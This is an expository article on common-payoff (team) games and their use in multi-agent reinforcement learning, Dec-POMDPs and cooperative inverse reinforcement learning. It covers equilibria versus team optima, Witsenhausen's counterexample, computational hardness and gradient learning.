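# Common-payoff games as a model of teams in multi-agent reinforcement learning, decentralised POMDPs and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

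## Background: games in which every player receives the same payoff

A common-payoff game is a game in which all players receive the same payoff for every outcome. No player has a reason to work against another, so their only problem is how to act well together. Economists first studied such games as models of firms and other organisations. Computer scientists now use them to train several learning agents on one reward (multi-agent reinforcement learning), to plan for a group whose members each see only part of the situation (decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs), and to design robots that help a person whose goal they must infer (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL). *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) treats all of these as cases of a single model.

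### Players, policies and equilibrium

Two drivers approach each other in a country with no traffic rules, and each must decide alone whether to keep left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass safely and both score 1; if not, both score 0. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) uses this as its standard example of a common-payoff game. Because the drivers always receive the same payoff, each cell of the payoff matrix needs only one number.

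| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Driver 1 keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

A normal-form game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions Aᵢ for each player i, and a payoff function uᵢ for each player, which assigns a number to every joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The payoff is common when uᵢ(a) = uⱼ(a) for every joint action a and every pair of players i and j. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives payoffs for the stag hunt in which two hunters both do best by hunting the stag together, for 4 each. If one hunts the stag alone while the other takes a hare, the first gets 1 and the second gets 3. Because these payoffs differ, the stag hunt is not a common-payoff game, even though the hunters agree about the best outcome.

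A policy, or strategy, is a player's rule for choosing what to do. In a game with a single move, a pure policy is just one action, and a mixed policy πᵢ is a probability distribution over actions. The players randomise independently, so the expected payoff of a joint policy weights each cell by the product of the players' probabilities:

U(π) = Σₐ u(a) · π₁(a₁) · … · πₙ(aₙ)

If driver 1 keeps left with probability p and driver 2 with probability q, their shared expected payoff is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If both probabilities are 0.9, the expected payoff is 0.82.

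A best response is a policy that maximises a player's expected payoff while the other players keep theirs fixed. Against a driver who keeps left with probability q, keeping left earns q and keeping right earns 1 − q. Left is therefore the best response when q is above one half and right when it is below, and at exactly one half every policy earns the same. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every player's policy is a best response to the others'. The drivers have three Nash equilibria, in which both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a fair coin. The coin-tossing equilibrium earns only 0.5, while the other two earn 1. A team optimum is a joint policy with the highest common payoff, so an equilibrium of a common-payoff game need not be a team optimum.

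In most games, no outcome can be called the best. Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain that adding up the players' payoffs does not identify one, because each player's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 1,000 changes no preference but can change which outcome has the largest sum. An outside observer can safely prefer one outcome to another only if some player gains and none loses (Pareto domination), and this often leaves several undominated outcomes that cannot be ranked against each other. When every player receives the same payoff, all undominated outcomes have the same value, so a team has an optimum in the same sense as a single decision-maker.

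### From the theory of teams to learning agents

The model goes back to the economist Jacob Marschak. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), he wanted a scientific theory of organisations, built from the economics of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory and the theory of communication. The whole task was too big, so he began with the team, a "particularly simple form of organization".

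Members of an organisation control different actions, act on different information and want different things. The theory of teams simplifies this by keeping the differences in action and information and dropping the differences in goals. Marschak and Roy Radner's 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams* defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests", a definition that *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2011) quotes. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, describes the assumption of common interests as a technical requirement that keeps the mathematics tractable.

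Ui also translates the older vocabulary into game theory. A team in Radner's 1962 paper on team decision problems is a game with private information and identical payoffs. Radner's "person-by-person maximal" decision rule, which control theorists still call "person-by-person optimal", is a Nash equilibrium. According to the textbook chapter *What Is Team Theory?*, the main problem of the field is to find conditions under which such an equilibrium is also an optimum. Learning agents face the same problem, but they act many times in a world that their own actions change, whereas the classical team decides once.

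Common-payoff games are also called "team games", "identical-interest games", "pure coordination games" and "common-reward games". Some people call them "cooperative games", but that term has long had another meaning in game theory. In the cooperative (or coalitional) games that Airiau surveys, parties form coalitions and then negotiate a fair division of what each coalition creates, whereas a common-payoff game has nothing to divide. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) uses "common-payoff" to avoid this confusion. Machine-learning researchers are less careful, and usually use "cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning" to mean only that the agents share a reward.

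### Games that unfold over time

A Markov game, or stochastic game, adds a state that changes as the agents act. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by the following: a finite set of agents; a finite set of states, some of which may end the game; a set of actions for each agent; a probability distribution over starting states; a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ after joint action a in state s; and a reward function for each agent. The Markov game has a common payoff when all agents share a single reward function R.

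At each step, all agents see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Every agent then receives the same reward, and the environment moves to the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and joint action. The payoff of a joint policy is the expected value of the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

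The designer of an environment decides whether the reward is common. Albrecht and colleagues describe a foraging task in which agents move around a grid and collect items. If every agent receives a reward of 1 whenever any agent collects an item, the game has a common payoff. Rewarding only the agents that took part in collecting the item would mean the game no longer has a common payoff, even with the same grid and moves.

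In a Dec-POMDP, the agents still share a reward but no longer see the state. Each receives its own observation, which may be incomplete or wrong. The table below follows the definition in Amato's *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and illustrates it with a small problem from Garrido-Merchán, in which two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors.

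| Part of the tuple | Meaning | In the rescue problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The decision-makers, finite in number | Two rescuers |
| States, with a starting distribution | The true condition of the world, hidden from the agents | Victim behind the left or the right door, with equal probability |
| Actions, one set per agent | What each agent can do | Enter left, enter right |
| Transition function | Probability of the next state, given the state and the joint action | Plays no part: the problem ends when the rescuers enter |
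| Reward function | One number for the whole team, given the state and the joint action | 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, a penalty if they split |
| Observations, one set per agent | What each agent may perceive | A signal pointing left or right |
| Observation function | Probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to | Each signal is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the other |
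| Horizon | Number of steps before the end | One |
| Discount factor | Weight of later rewards | Not needed for one step |

A policy in a Dec-POMDP maps an agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. The agent needs this history because a single observation may give little information about the state. Amato notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. No agent can condition its actions on what its teammates saw. In the rescue problem, the victim is 94 per cent likely to be on the left if both rescuers' signals point left. But each rescuer sees only its own signal, and given that signal alone the probability is 80 per cent.

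### A sequential game as a payoff table

The definitions of best response and equilibrium carry over to these longer games because any finite sequential game can also be written as a payoff table. Emmons and colleagues describe the conversion, in which each action in the table stands for a complete policy that specifies what the agent will do after every history it could encounter. Once every agent has picked a policy, only chance affects the outcome, so averaging over chance gives one payoff for that combination of policies.

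A rescuer who gets one of two signals and then chooses one of two doors has four such plans. Two ignore the signal (always enter left, always enter right), one follows it, and one goes against it. The table below uses an illustrative penalty of 5 for splitting up.

| | Always left | Always right | Follow signal | Oppose signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always left** | 0 | −5 | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| **Always right** | −5 | 0 | 0.5 | −5.5 |
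| **Follow signal** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | −3.4 |
| **Oppose signal** | −5.5 | −5.5 | −3.4 | −7.6 |

Both signals are correct with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they disagree with probability 0.32. If both rescuers follow their signals, their expected payoff is therefore 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32 × 5 = 4.4, which is the highest entry in the table and so the team optimum. Averaging over the observations and the hidden state leaves a game of the same type as the drivers', with four actions per player instead of two. In this game, a mixed policy is a probability distribution over plans.

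So a theorem about finite common-payoff tables also holds for Markov games and Dec-POMDPs with finitely many steps. But the table grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations and makes its first move before observing anything. Over three steps it can meet 7 different histories, which gives it 2⁷ = 128 plans. Over five steps it can meet 31 histories, which gives it more than two billion plans. Chu and Halpern point out in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* that a table with a common payoff is trivial to solve by scanning for the largest entry, but that it can be exponentially larger than the original game. The conversion is therefore useful for proofs but impractical for solving anything but toy problems.

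### Three settings with one payoff structure

CIRL, also known as an assistance game, is a common-payoff game between a human who knows the reward and a robot that does not. The robot's payoff is the human's payoff, so the robot must learn what to maximise while it is acting.

The three settings agree about payoffs and differ in nearly everything else.

| | Multi-agent learning with a shared reward | Dec-POMDP planning | CIRL |
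|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sees what** | Every agent sees the state, or each sees only its own observations | Each agent sees only its own observations | Both see the state and each other's actions; only the human sees the goal |
| **Who knows the reward function** | Usually no agent; agents learn from the rewards they receive | The planner | The human |
| **Who chooses the policies** | Learning algorithms that a designer sets up | One planner, for all agents | The human chooses one, the robot's designer the other |
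| **Are they chosen together?** | Sometimes: training may be joint or separate | Yes, before play begins | In the ideal solution, yes; in use, only the robot's half is open to design |

The learning column varies the most. Game theorists usually assume that the players know the whole game. In multi-agent learning, according to Albrecht and colleagues, an agent typically does not know even its own reward function and learns about it only through the individual rewards it receives. Training arrangements also differ. Amato distinguishes methods that train and run all agents centrally, methods that train centrally but leave each agent to act on its own observations, and methods in which every agent learns separately from the start. The second arrangement is the most common.

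Who chooses the policies matters as much as who sees the state. Sokota and colleagues consider only the case where a single party specifies every agent, including any learning procedure the agents have coordinated on beforehand. They distinguish this from ad hoc coordination, in which some of the teammates come from elsewhere. Even when the payoff table is the same in both cases, a designer must control both rescuers to be able to simply choose the pair of actions with the highest payoff.

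### What a shared payoff leaves open

A common payoff is a strong assumption. It means that players share one objective and have no private interests, so none has a reason to shirk or to mislead a teammate. Ui points out that more information therefore always benefits a team, whereas it can harm players whose goals differ. Readers can easily take the assumption to imply more than it does.

Players with a common payoff can still have different information, as in the rescue example, and different beliefs. Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry on teams, lists common beliefs and common interests as separate parts of the definition. Suppose one rescuer thinks the signals are correct 80 per cent of the time and the other thinks they are correct only half the time, which would make them worthless. The second rescuer values the plan "both follow your signal" at −2.5 and thinks the pair would do better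 to agree on a door and ignore the signals. The two disagree about what to do even though they want the same thing. Chu and Halpern avoid this problem by assuming that the game is common knowledge, meaning that every player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This assumption is not guaranteed to hold for learning agents, which start out knowing almost nothing about the game.

Even common knowledge of the game does not ensure that the players agree on a plan. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating a common-payoff game as a single decision-maker's problem over joint actions is correct for a central planner, who can send both drivers to the left. For agents who choose separately, this treatment still gives the correct optimal value, but it doesn't show which of several optimal joint actions each agent will pick. The two drivers may know everything about their game, including that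 the other wants to pass safely, and still meet head-on. Both keeping left and both keeping right give the same payoff, so the drivers need something from outside the game, such as a traffic law, to settle which side to use.

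## What a Nash equilibrium does and does not guarantee a team

A traffic law is enough for the two drivers because keeping left and keeping right are equally good. Most teams have equilibria of different quality. Every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium, but a team can also settle on an equilibrium whose payoff is arbitrarily far below the optimum.

### Every team optimum is an equilibrium

A team optimum π* is a Nash equilibrium. If an agent could raise its own payoff by switching to another policy while the others kept theirs, it would raise the common payoff too, since all agents receive the same payoff. This is impossible because π* already has the highest common payoff of any joint policy.

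Emmons and colleagues credit this point to Marschak and Radner's 1972 book and call it obvious. It depends on the players sharing a payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, the outcome with the largest total payoff is not an equilibrium, because each player can gain at the other's expense.

A finite common-payoff game always has an optimum in which nobody randomises. The expected payoff of a mixed joint policy is a weighted average of cells in the payoff table, so it cannot exceed the largest cell. The joint action in that cell is therefore a team optimum, and so a pure Nash equilibrium. Other games may have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so one of them can always gain by turning its coin over. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) reports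 the same contrast for Markov games. A team with discounted payoffs always has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, whereas a general Markov game may have no deterministic equilibrium of that kind.

Agents can also reach an equilibrium without searching for the largest cell. Suppose each agent starts with a pure policy and they take turns, each switching only if another pure policy would strictly raise the payoff given what the others are doing. Game theorists call such a sequence of switches an improvement path. Every switch raises the common payoff, so the same joint policy can never occur twice. There are finitely many pure joint policies, so the switching must stop, and it stops only when no agent can gain by changing to another pure policy alone. No agent can gain by changing to a mixed policy either, because a mixed policy's payoff is an average of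 the payoffs of pure policies, so the final joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

It matters that the drivers take turns. If one keeps left, the other keeps right and both switch at the same moment, they are still mismatched, and this can repeat forever. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe the same cycle in a game of their own and break it with inertia, meaning that an agent that would otherwise switch keeps its old policy with some fixed probability. Eventually only one of the two switches, so the agents don't have to decide whose turn it is.

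### What an equilibrium rules out

An equilibrium is useful between rivals because no player gains by deviating from it alone, so nobody has to enforce it. Members of a team have no wish to gain at each other's expense, so they don't need enforcement in the first place. For a team, the equilibrium condition is only a narrow test of whether the joint policy is any good.

Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 pure joint actions. Checking whether one of them is an equilibrium means comparing it with 40 others, four for each agent. The check covers any change by a single agent, including a switch to a completely different plan, but it does not cover even a small change made by two agents together.

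A game from Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, shows what can slip through.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 2 | −10 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −10 | 6 |

Both matching cells, (a, a) and (b, b), are equilibria. If one agent switches from a to b while the other keeps playing a, their shared payoff falls from 2 to −10. Both agents would prefer (b, b), and both may know this, but neither can reach it by changing only its own action.

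There is a third equilibrium, in mixed policies. Let q be the probability that agent 2 plays a. Agent 1's expected payoff is then 2q − 10(1 − q) = 12q − 10 from playing a, and −10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 16q from playing b. The two are equal at q = 4/7, and the game is symmetric, so both agents playing a with probability 4/7 is an equilibrium. Its expected payoff is −22/7, or about −3.14, which is worse than the −3 they would get if each chose by tossing a fair coin.

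The reason is easier to see with the payoff in another form. If agent 1 plays a with probability p,

U(p, q) = −22/7 + 28(p − 4/7)(q − 4/7)

When one agent plays a with probability 4/7, the product is zero whatever its partner does, so the partner cannot raise the payoff alone. If both agents shift towards a, or both towards b, the product becomes positive and the payoff rises.

### Where turn-taking ends

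If the agents alternate best responses in this game and agent 1 moves first, agent 1 plays a if q is above 4/7 and b if q is below it. Agent 2 then matches agent 1's action, and the process stops. Agent 1's starting policy does not affect the outcome, because its first move replaces that policy.

Sinha and colleagues start both agents at a probability of 0.9 for a, and then at 0.1:

| Starting probability of a, both agents | Payoff at the start | After agent 1 responds | After agent 2 responds |
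|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.12 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 4.4 | 6 |

The payoff rises at every step in both rows. An engineer watching only the first run would see steady progress and then convergence, with no sign that the team had missed an equilibrium worth three times as much. If agent 2's starting probability were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, three runs in seven would end at the inferior equilibrium.

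Sinha and colleagues try to escape such traps by making the agents optimistic at first. Each agent maximises (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], with λ > 0, instead of the expected payoff E[X]. The exponential gives high payoffs extra weight. Against a partner that plays a nine times in ten, agent 1 will choose b once λ exceeds about 0.55, and agent 2 then follows, which gives the team the payoff of 6. The algorithm gradually lowers λ to zero, so it finishes with ordinary best responses from what is hopefully a better starting point, but it still guarantees only an equilibrium.

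Multi-agent learning methods more elaborate than best responses can also stop at a suboptimal joint policy. These include gradient methods, which change policies in small steps.

### The gap has no upper limit

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 0 for (0, 0), K for (1, 1) and −P for a mismatch, where K and P are positive. If only one agent switches from (0, 0), the team's payoff falls to −P, so (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium however large K is. A Nash equilibrium can therefore fall short of the team's best payoff by any amount.

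The loss can be large relative to the game's whole range of payoffs, so its size is not just a result of the units chosen. With K = 100 and P = 1, payoffs run from −1 to 100, and an equilibrium with payoff 0 falls short of the maximum by 99 per cent of that range.

How much a team loses at a bad equilibrium does not by itself determine how hard it is to leave. An agent does better with 1 than with 0 when its partner plays 1 with probability above P/(K + 2P). In the example just given that threshold is 1/102, so the agent gains by switching to 1 even if its partner tries 1 only one time in fifty. If P is much larger than K, the threshold is close to one half, and occasional experiments by the partner will not make switching worthwhile. A bad equilibrium can be harder to leave in a larger team. If n agents receive K when all of them play 1, 0 when all of them play 0, and −P otherwise, no group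 smaller than the whole team can gain by leaving the bad equilibrium.

Yongacoglu and colleagues use a similar game, played repeatedly, to argue that a learning algorithm that guarantees only an equilibrium is unsatisfactory for an engineer who wants good performance. In their version, a bad equilibrium loses 2a at every step, where a is any positive number. With discount factor β, the total loss is 2a/(1 − β), which is 100 times the single-step loss when β = 0.99.

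### When an equilibrium is enough

None of this happens in one important class of teams. In a static team, chance alone determines what each agent observes. Each agent i observes yᵢ and chooses an action uᵢ, typically a real number, by a rule γᵢ(yᵢ). A joint policy is stationary when no small change to one agent's rule alters the expected payoff to first order. Radner proved in 1962 that if the common payoff is concave and differentiable in all the actions jointly, under some technical conditions every stationary joint policy is a team optimum. With unrestricted actions and suitable smoothness, every equilibrium is stationary, so under Radner's conditions every equilibrium is optimal.

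A payoff is concave if its value halfway between any two joint actions is at least the average of its values at those two. If a team's payoff is concave and differentiable then, technicalities aside, no joint policy does better than a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose we move in a straight line from an equilibrium towards any other joint policy, changing all the agents' rules together. Because the payoff is differentiable, its initial rate of change is the sum of the rates from changing one agent's rule at a time. None of those rates is positive at an equilibrium. A concave function that doesn't rise at the start of a line cannot rise further along it, so the other joint policy is no better.

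Two agents set levers to u₁ and u₂, and want the sum to match an unknown quantity θ, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Each agent measures θ with its own independent Gaussian error, also of mean 0 and variance 1. The common payoff is −(θ − u₁ − u₂)². If agent 2 sets its lever to c times its measurement, agent 1's best response is to set its lever to (1 − c)/2 times its own measurement. The two multipliers are equal at c = 1/3, which gives an equilibrium with an expected payoff of −1/3. A single planner who saw both measurements would also estimate θ as one third of their sum, so pooling the information would not improve the payoff. Each best response halves the multiplier's distance from 1/3, so alternating best responses converge to this equilibrium from any starting value of c.

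The theorem needs both concavity and differentiability. Suppose two agents choose efforts x and y between 0 and 1, and the payoff is the smaller of the two. This payoff is concave but has a kink wherever the efforts are equal. Every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, including (0, 0), because neither agent can raise the payoff by changing its effort alone. In the game with payoffs 2, 6 and −10, the expected payoff is smooth in the agents' probabilities but not concave. It is 2 when both play a and 6 when both play b, but −3 halfway between, which is below their average of 4.

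The result also requires the best attainable payoff to be finite, and Radner needed a further assumption of "local finiteness". *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes this assumption as too restrictive for some applications, and presents weaker conditions due to Krainak and colleagues. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) extends the result differently, by requiring the expected cost given what an agent knows to be convex, instead of the cost itself. These extensions still concern static teams.

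### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The lever problem has linear relationships, a quadratic payoff and Gaussian noise, and its optimal rules are linear in the measurements. Control theorists had hoped that linear rules would be optimal in every problem of this kind. In *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, Witsenhausen (1968) pointed out that this had been proved only for problems where a single station with perfect memory chooses all the actions, and showed that the claim is false without that condition.

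His problem has two agents and a single number for a state. In the notation of Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, it goes as follows:

1. Chance draws X₀ from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Agent 1 sees X₀ exactly and moves the state to X₁, at a cost of k²(X₁ − X₀)².
3. Agent 2 sees Y = X₁ + N, where N is Gaussian noise with variance 1.
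4. Agent 2 chooses U₂, and the team pays a further (X₁ − U₂)².

Both agents want to minimise the expected total cost, which is the same as maximising a common payoff. Agent 1 has perfect information but its actions add to the cost, while agent 2 has poor information but can act without adding to the cost. If agent 2 also knew what agent 1 knows, it could work out X₁ and the total cost would be zero.

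*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) works out the standard case of k = 0.2 and σ = 5. The team's loss is about 0.9615 if agent 1 does nothing and exactly 1 if agent 1 moves the state to zero. Under the best linear rules, agent 1 removes either about 4 per cent or about 96 per cent of X₀. Both give a loss of 0.96, which is barely better than doing nothing.

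A crude nonlinear rule does far better. Agent 1 moves the state to +4 if X₀ is positive and to −4 if it is negative. Agent 2 looks only at the sign of Y and chooses +4 or −4 to match. Agent 1's moves add less than 0.3634 to the expected cost. Agent 2 makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction. Each mistake has a cost of 64, but mistakes are so rare that they add less than 0.0108 to the expected cost. The total is therefore below 0.3742. Choosing the two points and agent 2's rule more carefully reduces it to about 0.3648.

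Agent 1's action does little to shrink the state, but it now serves as a message that makes the state easy for agent 2 to infer.

Both of the best linear solutions are Nash equilibria, even when the agents may use nonlinear rules. If agent 2's rule is linear, agent 1 faces a quadratic problem whose solution is linear. If agent 1's rule is linear, then X₁ and Y are jointly Gaussian, and agent 2's best estimate of X₁ is linear in Y. So neither agent can improve on 0.96 alone. Moving the state to ±4 and reading only the sign are each worthwhile only if the other agent does its part. As in the game with payoffs 2, 6 and −10, the agents must change their rules together to do better, even though every individual cost here is a smooth convex function.

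Longer chains of agents add more locally best solutions where a team can get stuck. Zhu and Başar study three agents, where agent 2 must both read a signal and send one to agent 3. At the same parameter values, they find three locally best sets of linear rules. One, which splits the work between the first two agents, has a cost of about 0.90, and the other two have costs of about 0.96. As the initial variance rises from below 22 to above 28, the set with the lowest cost changes twice, and each time the best rules change abruptly.

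Radner's theorem does not apply because agent 1's rule changes what agent 2 observes. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, list the assumption that strategies do not affect anyone's information among the main limits of static team theory. *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies* (2017) removes the dependence for this problem by a change of variables. In the rewritten version the two agents observe independent Gaussian variables that no action can affect, so the team is static. The change multiplies the cost by exp(y₂u₁ − u₁²/2), where u₁ is the state after agent 1's move and y₂ is agent 2's observation. This factor compensates for the observations no longer responding to u₁. It also drives the cost towards zero as u₁ becomes very large in either direction. A cost that is positive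 in the middle and falls to zero on both sides is not convex, so Radner's theorem does not apply to the rewritten problem either.

Lu and Li prove exactly when signalling is worthwhile. For every σ, there is a critical value of k. The linear solution is the unique optimum when k is at or above this value, and every optimal rule for agent 1 is nonlinear when k is below it. The critical value is zero when σ is at most one half, so linear rules are then always optimal. It rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 it is about 1.98. The standard case of k = 0.2 is far below it, so the optimal rules there are nonlinear.

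In that region the optimum is also hard to describe. Lu and Li show that an optimal rule for agent 1 cannot be defined exactly by polynomial equations and inequalities, or by any of a much wider class of "tame" functions, though good approximations may still exist. They also cite Mitter and Sahai's earlier result that rules which round the state to a set of fixed points can beat the best linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Since the best linear rules form an equilibrium, the gap between equilibrium and optimum has no limit in Witsenhausen's problem either.

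### The cost of finding the best equilibrium

In a common-payoff game, the best equilibrium is the team optimum, and scanning a written-out payoff table finds it in time proportional to the number of cells. Finding a good equilibrium is harder in general games. As Chu and Halpern note, citing Gilboa and Zemel, deciding whether a general game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least some target payoff is NP-complete, even when the full table is given. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

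The table is usually too large to write out, so a practical algorithm has to work from a shorter description of the game, such as its tree of moves. Chu and Halpern prove that deciding whether a team can reach a given expected payoff is then NP-complete, even with two agents who each move once after a single chance event.

The proof turns a logic problem called 3SAT into a team game. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms, such as "x or not-y or z". In the game, chance picks a clause and one of its terms at random. Agent 1 sees only the variable in that term and declares it true or false. Agent 2 sees only the clause and points to one of its terms. Both agents receive 3 if agent 2 points to the term that chance picked and agent 1's declaration makes it true, and 0 otherwise. Agent 2 picks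 the same term as chance one time in three, so the expected payoff is the share of clauses in which agent 2's chosen term is true. This payoff can reach 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause, so a method that always finds the team optimum quickly would also solve 3SAT quickly.

It is easy to find an equilibrium of this game, but hard to tell whether a better one exists. With n clauses, the expected payoff can take only n + 1 values, so agents that take turns improving it must stop after at most n switches, and each best response is quick to compute.

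The problem is hard because several agents must act on limited information. Chu and Halpern point out that without the chance event, the agents could look through the final payoffs and follow the path to the best one. The optimum is also easy to find with only one agent. The problem stays NP-complete even if each agent's observation always narrows the possibilities to three, and accepting a fixed fraction of the optimal payoff does not make it easier.

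Planning optimally in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, as Sinha and colleagues recount, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general. In an assistance game, an assistant sees a person's actions but not the person's goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm for these games can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best joint policy's payoff, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The paper's learning algorithms approach that fraction over many rounds of play.

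## Gradient learning and when its stopping points are equilibria

Finding the team optimum usually takes too much computation, so most learning agents improve their policies gradually. A gradient method computes the direction of change that raises the payoff fastest, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. In a payoff table, a joint policy that no small change can improve is always a Nash equilibrium. The same holds in a Markov game whose state every agent sees, provided the team visits every state. Agents with less flexible policies can stop at joint policies that one of them could improve alone.

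### Small steps in a payoff table

Suppose every agent except agent i keeps its mixed policy fixed. Each term of the expected payoff U(π) contains exactly one of agent i's probabilities, so U is linear in πᵢ. The same holds for every agent, so U is multilinear, meaning linear in each agent's policy separately. Now suppose agent i could gain g by switching from πᵢ to another policy πᵢ′. If it plays πᵢ′ with a small probability t and πᵢ otherwise, it gains exactly tg, which is positive however small t is. An arbitrarily small change can therefore improve any joint policy that is not an equilibrium, so every local optimum is an equilibrium.

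In the game with payoffs 2, 6 and −10, suppose agent 1 always plays a and agent 2 plays a one time in ten. The expected payoff is −8.8. If agent 1 switched to b, the expected payoff would rise by 13.2 to 4.4. Moving one percentage point of probability from a to b would raise it by 0.132.

The converse is false. The mixed equilibrium of the same game, in which both agents play a with probability 4/7, is a saddle point. The gradient is zero there, but the payoff rises if both agents shift their probabilities in the same direction and falls if they shift them in opposite directions. Agents that start exactly there stay there, but almost any small disturbance sends them away.

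*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves a general version of this for one-shot and Markov games. An equilibrium is strict if any agent that changes its policy alone lowers the common payoff. Every strict equilibrium is a strict local maximum of that payoff. An equilibrium in which every agent gives every action a positive probability is a saddle point, unless the payoff is constant.

Strict equilibria are always pure, because an agent that mixes two actions at an equilibrium gets the same payoff from each and could change the mix without losing anything. When agents shift a small probability t away from a strict equilibrium, they lose an amount of payoff proportional to t. Any gain from two agents shifting together is proportional to t², which is too small to offset the loss. If both agents in the example move probability t from a to b, starting from (a, a), their payoff is 2 −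 24t + 28t². It stays below 2 until t exceeds 6/7, so gradient learners that reach this inferior equilibrium do not leave it. Which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start.

### Markov games and potential functions

In a Markov game the payoff is no longer linear in an agent's policy, because the agent's actions in one state affect which states the team visits later. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it spends in a state, and stays for another step with probability p. With discount factor γ, its payoff is 1/(1 − γp), which is not linear in p.

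Most results on gradient learning in these games concern a class slightly wider than common-payoff games. Let Vᵢ(π) be agent i's expected discounted payoff and let π₋ᵢ stand for the other agents' policies. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a single function Φ such that

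Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent, every starting state and every pair of policies πᵢ and πᵢ′. When one agent changes its policy alone, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential Φ. In a common-payoff game, Φ is simply the common payoff.

When players' rewards differ, a game can have a potential function in each state without being a Markov potential game. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, player A earns 2 per step in state 0, player B earns 2 per step in state 1, and the state changes whenever their actions differ. Actions don't affect immediate rewards, so the players have no conflict within a state. But A prefers state 0 and B prefers state 1, so choosing the next state is a game of matching pennies. The game has no deterministic equilibrium, whereas every Markov potential game has at least one. Teammates who share a reward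 cannot have this conflict, because any given state has the same value to all of them.

### Gradient domination

Without linearity, an agent's payoff could in principle have a low peak that is cut off from a higher one. A property called gradient domination rules this out. While its teammates keep their policies fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem with the teammates as part of the environment. Let Aᵢ(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s: how much agent i gains, on average over its teammates' actions, by playing a once and then returning to its current policy. Let d(s) be the discounted share of time that the team spends in state s now, and d′(s) the share after agent i switches to πᵢ′. Then

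total gain from switching = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ πᵢ′(a | s) Aᵢ(s, a)

first-order gain from moving towards πᵢ′ = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) Σₐ πᵢ′(a | s) Aᵢ(s, a)

The two expressions differ only in how they weight the states. The total gain uses the states the team would visit after the switch, and the gradient uses the states it visits now. In every state the best action has an advantage of at least zero, so

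gain from the best response ≤ (largest value of d′(s)/d(s)) × (largest first-order gain)

If no small change helps agent i to first order, the right-hand side is zero, so agent i is already playing a best response. With only one state, the ratio is 1 and the argument reduces to the one for payoff tables.

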